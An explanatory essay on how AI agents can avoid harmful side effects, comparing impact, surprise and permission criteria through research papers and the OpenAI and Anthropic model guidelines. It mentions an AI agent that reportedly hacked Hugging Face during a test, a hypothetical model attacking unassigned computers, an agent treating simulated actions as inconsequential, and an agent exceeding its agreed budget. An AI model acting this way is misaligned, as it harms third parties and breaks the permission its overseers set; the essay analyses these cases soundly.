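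Zhang, Durfee and Singh describe side effects as changes that may "negatively surprise" the user, but their robot never estimates what the user predicts. It compares each feature with its starting value, so their method uses an impact criterion with a starting-state baseline. That works in their grid, where only the robot changes anything. On the sushi belt, the customer's meal would count as a change to a locked feature, so the robot might have to stop the customer from eating to stay within its limits.

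The method handles the open door better. The user can say that the robot may open a door as long as it closes the door by the end. The robot asks whether it may use the door at all and whether it may dirty the carpet. It doesn't ask whether it may leave the door open, because closing it takes only one extra step. Closing the door is then a condition of the user's permission, and the designer doesn't need a baseline that rewards it.

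Sometimes the robot has no safe policy to fall back on. *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, by the same three researchers, describes an algorithm for that case. The algorithm asks about as few side effects as possible until it finds a safe policy or proves that none exists.

### Learning which changes people mind

A robot can ask about the carpet only if it knows that dirtying the carpet might matter. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, study agents that start work without this knowledge. In their example, a robot dirties a rug by pushing a box over it, because the robot's designers overlooked the rug.

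Their agent first works out the best it can do on its task, then reduces side effects as far as it can without giving up more than a fixed amount of task reward, called the slack. If pushing the box over the rug takes 20 steps and going around takes 26, a slack of 6 protects the rug, but a user who won't wait that long has to accept some dirt. Once the agent knows which actions do damage, it can calculate the slack it needs by planning once with those actions and once without them. Setting the slack, unlike setting the penalty weight λ, doesn't require anyone to say how many steps a clean rug is worth. But an agent that always puts its task first is unsuitable where the damage could be dangerous, and the researchers limit the method to milder harm.

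The agent learns what counts as damage from feedback. The researchers compared several kinds in simulated worlds, including one where a car could splash pedestrians by driving fast through puddles:

- **Approval:** the agent picks actions at random, and a person approves or rejects each one.
- **Correction:** a person watches the agent work, stops it when it does something unacceptable, and names a better action.
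- **Demonstration:** a person does the task, and the agent assumes that any action of its own that differs from hers is harmful.

Corrections needed the fewest examples, but they require someone to watch the agent constantly. Strict approval greatly reduced side effects after about 500 answers, which is a lot for one robot's owner to give. Lenient approvers, who rejected only severe damage, taught the agent nothing about mild damage.

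The demonstration method is the closest to an expectation criterion, because it treats a departure from what the person would do as a sign of harm. It didn't reliably minimize side effects, even with more demonstrations. The researchers attribute this to the agent seeing too few examples of bad actions and learning nothing about situations the person never entered. The method would also treat a harmless difference, like taking the back door, as damage.

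An earlier survey by the same researchers, *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, warns that human feedback can be expensive, biased or late. An agent may also see that it has scratched a wall but not recognise the scratch as a problem, so it never asks about it. When it does ask, it has to use terms the user understands, and the survey describes finding such terms as largely an open problem.

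The user may also have a better response than yes or no, such as rolling up the rug. Saisubramanian and colleagues' 2022 paper develops this idea too and mentions studies in which people were generally willing to make small changes to their surroundings to prevent side effects.

### When should the agent ask?

An impact penalty normally discourages the agent from acting. Lindner and colleagues suggest that the agent could instead treat a high penalty as a reason to ask for feedback, particularly when the penalty conflicts with the task reward.

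Asking permission would help with the demolition robot, where any penalty light enough to allow the job was too light to protect the neighbour's fence. The robot could get permission to demolish the house and carry on. But if it asks only whether it may cause a large impact, and its owner says yes, the permission doesn't distinguish the fence from the house. If it lists what it plans to change, the designer can use the approved plan as the baseline. Then only departures from the plan, such as damage to the fence, count towards the robot's impact.

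The agent could also take surprise into account when deciding whether to ask. The table compares three rules.

| Action | Example | Ask if it is surprising or high-impact | Ask only if it is both | Ask if it is high-impact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected, low impact | Shelving the books | No | No | No |
| Surprising, low impact | Sorting them by colour | Yes | No | No |
| Expected, high impact | Deleting backups, as the user predicted | Yes | No | Yes |
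| Surprising, high impact | Throwing the books away | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Suppose an agent considers 1,000 actions in a day. Of these, 900 are expected and harmless, 80 are surprising and harmless, 15 are expected and high-impact, and 5 are surprising and high-impact. If the agent asks about every action that is surprising or high-impact, it asks 100 questions and covers all 20 high-impact actions. If it asks only about actions that are both, it asks 5 questions and misses the other 15 high-impact actions. If it asks based on impact alone, it asks 20 questions and covers all the high-impact actions.

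The extra 80 questions waste the user's time and can also make her overlook high-impact actions. Suppose she reads 20 requests a day carefully and approves the rest out of habit. If the agent asks only about high-impact actions, she reads every request. If it sends her 100 requests and she can't tell which ones matter, she reads a fifth of them, so on average she properly considers only 4 of the 20 high-impact actions. She would consider 5 if the agent asked only when both criteria were met.

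These figures are based on an impact measure that makes no mistakes. Suppose instead that it misses 4 of the 20 high-impact actions, and that one of those 4 is surprising. If the agent also asked about surprising actions, it would catch that one but ask 81 more questions. The extra questions would be more worthwhile if most of the damage that the measure missed was also surprising. For example, a designer who knows that the measure leaves out the neighbours' property might have the agent ask about surprising actions only when they involve that property.

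### Permission as a third criterion

Even an agent that uses impact alone to decide when to ask will ask needless questions. The owner who hired the demolition robot has already told it to knock down the house. The robot doesn't need to check again because the action is authorised, meaning that someone entitled to allow it has done so.

Permission is different from both prediction and impact. The owner of a clumsy dishwashing robot predicts a chipped cup but hasn't agreed to one, while a passenger who tells a car to take any route it likes has permitted routes she would never have predicted. A robot that reads its owner's diary without asking acts without permission, though it may leave everything in the room unchanged.

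A designer can combine permission with impact by having the agent ask only about high-impact actions that nobody has allowed yet. If the user in the example had already requested 12 of the 15 expected high-impact actions, the agent would ask 8 questions a day instead of 20.

The rules in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public document describing how the company wants its models to behave, depend heavily on permission. This October 2025 edition has since been replaced, but it shows how the two criteria can work together.

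| Rule in the 2025 edition | Criterion |
|---|---|
| Work within a "clear, mutually understood scope of autonomy" | Permission |
| Stay within that scope even if leaving it would benefit the user | Permission |
| Don't acquire resources unless "explicitly authorized" | Permission |
| Minimize side effects, "especially irreversible ones" | Impact |
| Make a backup before an irreversible step | Impact |
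| Avoid "unexpected, durable negative outcomes" that the user may not have meant to allow | All three |

The scope sets out which goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, and when it must stop and ask. For a business trip to London, for example, the model proposes the dates, a budget of $4,000 and a 24-hour deadline for the bookings, then waits for the user to agree. Every scope must have an end time, after which the model stops until someone confirms a new scope.

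The attainable utility measure would penalize an agent for gaining administrator rights even if its task required them. OpenAI's rule on resources instead lets the agent take those rights if it has explicit permission. This rule doesn't require anyone to measure power, but the rule itself doesn't prevent a careless user from granting too much.

OpenAI uses "bad surprise" to mean unexpected, lasting harm that the user may not have meant to allow. An action must be both surprising and harmful to count, which excludes harmless acts like sorting books by colour and damage that the user fully expected. OpenAI separately tells its models to minimize side effects of every kind, which covers expected damage too. Since any action that leads to a bad surprise already has a harmful side effect, the wording about surprise mostly adds emphasis to that rule.

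OpenAI also warned that a scope so narrow that the user has to confirm trivial actions could "habituate the user to automatically confirming all requests".

The model should do nothing when two of its highest-ranking rules conflict. Like an inaction baseline, this makes sense for an agent that books hotels but not for one that is steering a car.

On 29 October 2026, OpenAI reorganized its Model Spec around five values, the first of which is faithfulness to human intent. In *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, the company argues that models taking more consequential actions need to understand what people intend, so that they can handle situations their instructions don't address. Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) describes a model helping someone compare job offers. The model may assume she still wants the predictable hours she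 mentioned earlier, provided it tells her so and lets her correct it.

The rule on side effects also changed. In 2025 it was a "root" rule, which neither users nor developers could override. According to Infobae, it is now a user-level rule, with clearer guidance on authorisation and on trade-offs between goals. Under the 2025 edition's definition, users and developers can explicitly override user-level rules. This gives permission more weight relative to impact, because a user who understands the risk can tell the agent to go ahead.

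Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models. Its summary includes not undermining "appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI", which protects people's ability to give and withdraw permission, and avoiding actions that are "inappropriate, dangerous, or harmful". The second is closest to an impact criterion, but it concerns harm rather than the amount of change. A chemical plant's controller that followed it would prefer ten tonnes of harmless waste to one tonne of poison, if it could tell them apart.

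These documents describe what the companies want. OpenAI said its models don't yet fully reflect the new edition, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

### Which cases separate the criteria?

CNA links the update to growing scrutiny after OpenAI disclosed that an AI agent had hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test. The break-in was surprising, harmful and unauthorized. A rule based on any one of these criteria would have counted against it, so the case gives no reason to prefer one rule to another.

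The examples that companies write for their models can have the same weakness. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) finds the new edition similar to the old one in philosophy and practice. His main new criticism is that in many of the added examples, several considerations all point to the same answer. Such examples don't teach a model what to do when the considerations conflict.

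Harm that people have come to expect distinguishes the criteria better. Suppose testers find that a model attacks computers outside its assigned targets in three of every ten simulated runs, although nobody asked it to. Anyone who reads their results should then expect some such attacks. A surprisal penalty based on that reader's predictions would be smaller than before, but a real attack would do just as much damage and would still be unauthorized.

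Simulated tests also create a difficulty for impact measures, because an agent that believes it is in a simulation could conclude that its actions have no real impact. In the 2025 Model Spec, OpenAI told its models to act as if side effects were real, even during tests, unless explicitly instructed otherwise. The Hugging Face case, which began as a test and affected a real company, shows why.

An agent can also exceed its permission while doing something helpful. Suppose the agent booking the London trip spends $4,100 to spare its user an overnight stop. She may be pleased, and may even have guessed the agent would do this, but it has still exceeded the budget she agreed to. Under the 2025 rules, it should have told her about the better flight and asked for another $100.

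An OpenAI example from 2025 shows that an action's impact can matter even when the user expects the action and has permitted it. A user tells the model to unsubscribe her from newsletters she doesn't read and to delete old promotional emails. OpenAI wanted the model to show her the list of newsletters first, and to suggest archiving the emails instead of deleting them. Her request leaves some doubt about which newsletters she means, but she clearly asked for the emails to be deleted and expects them to disappear. The model would suggest archiving them because a mistaken deletion would be hard to undo.

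Users can now override the rule on side effects, so a user could presumably tell the model to delete all her emails without archiving them. That seems reasonable because the emails are hers. A farmer could also tell his irrigation agent to drain the village's wells, but the water isn't his to give away. In 2025, OpenAI told its models to avoid disrupting non-users as well as users. An agent that follows such a rule needs a measure of impact that includes effects on the villagers, even if the farmer has clearly given permission.
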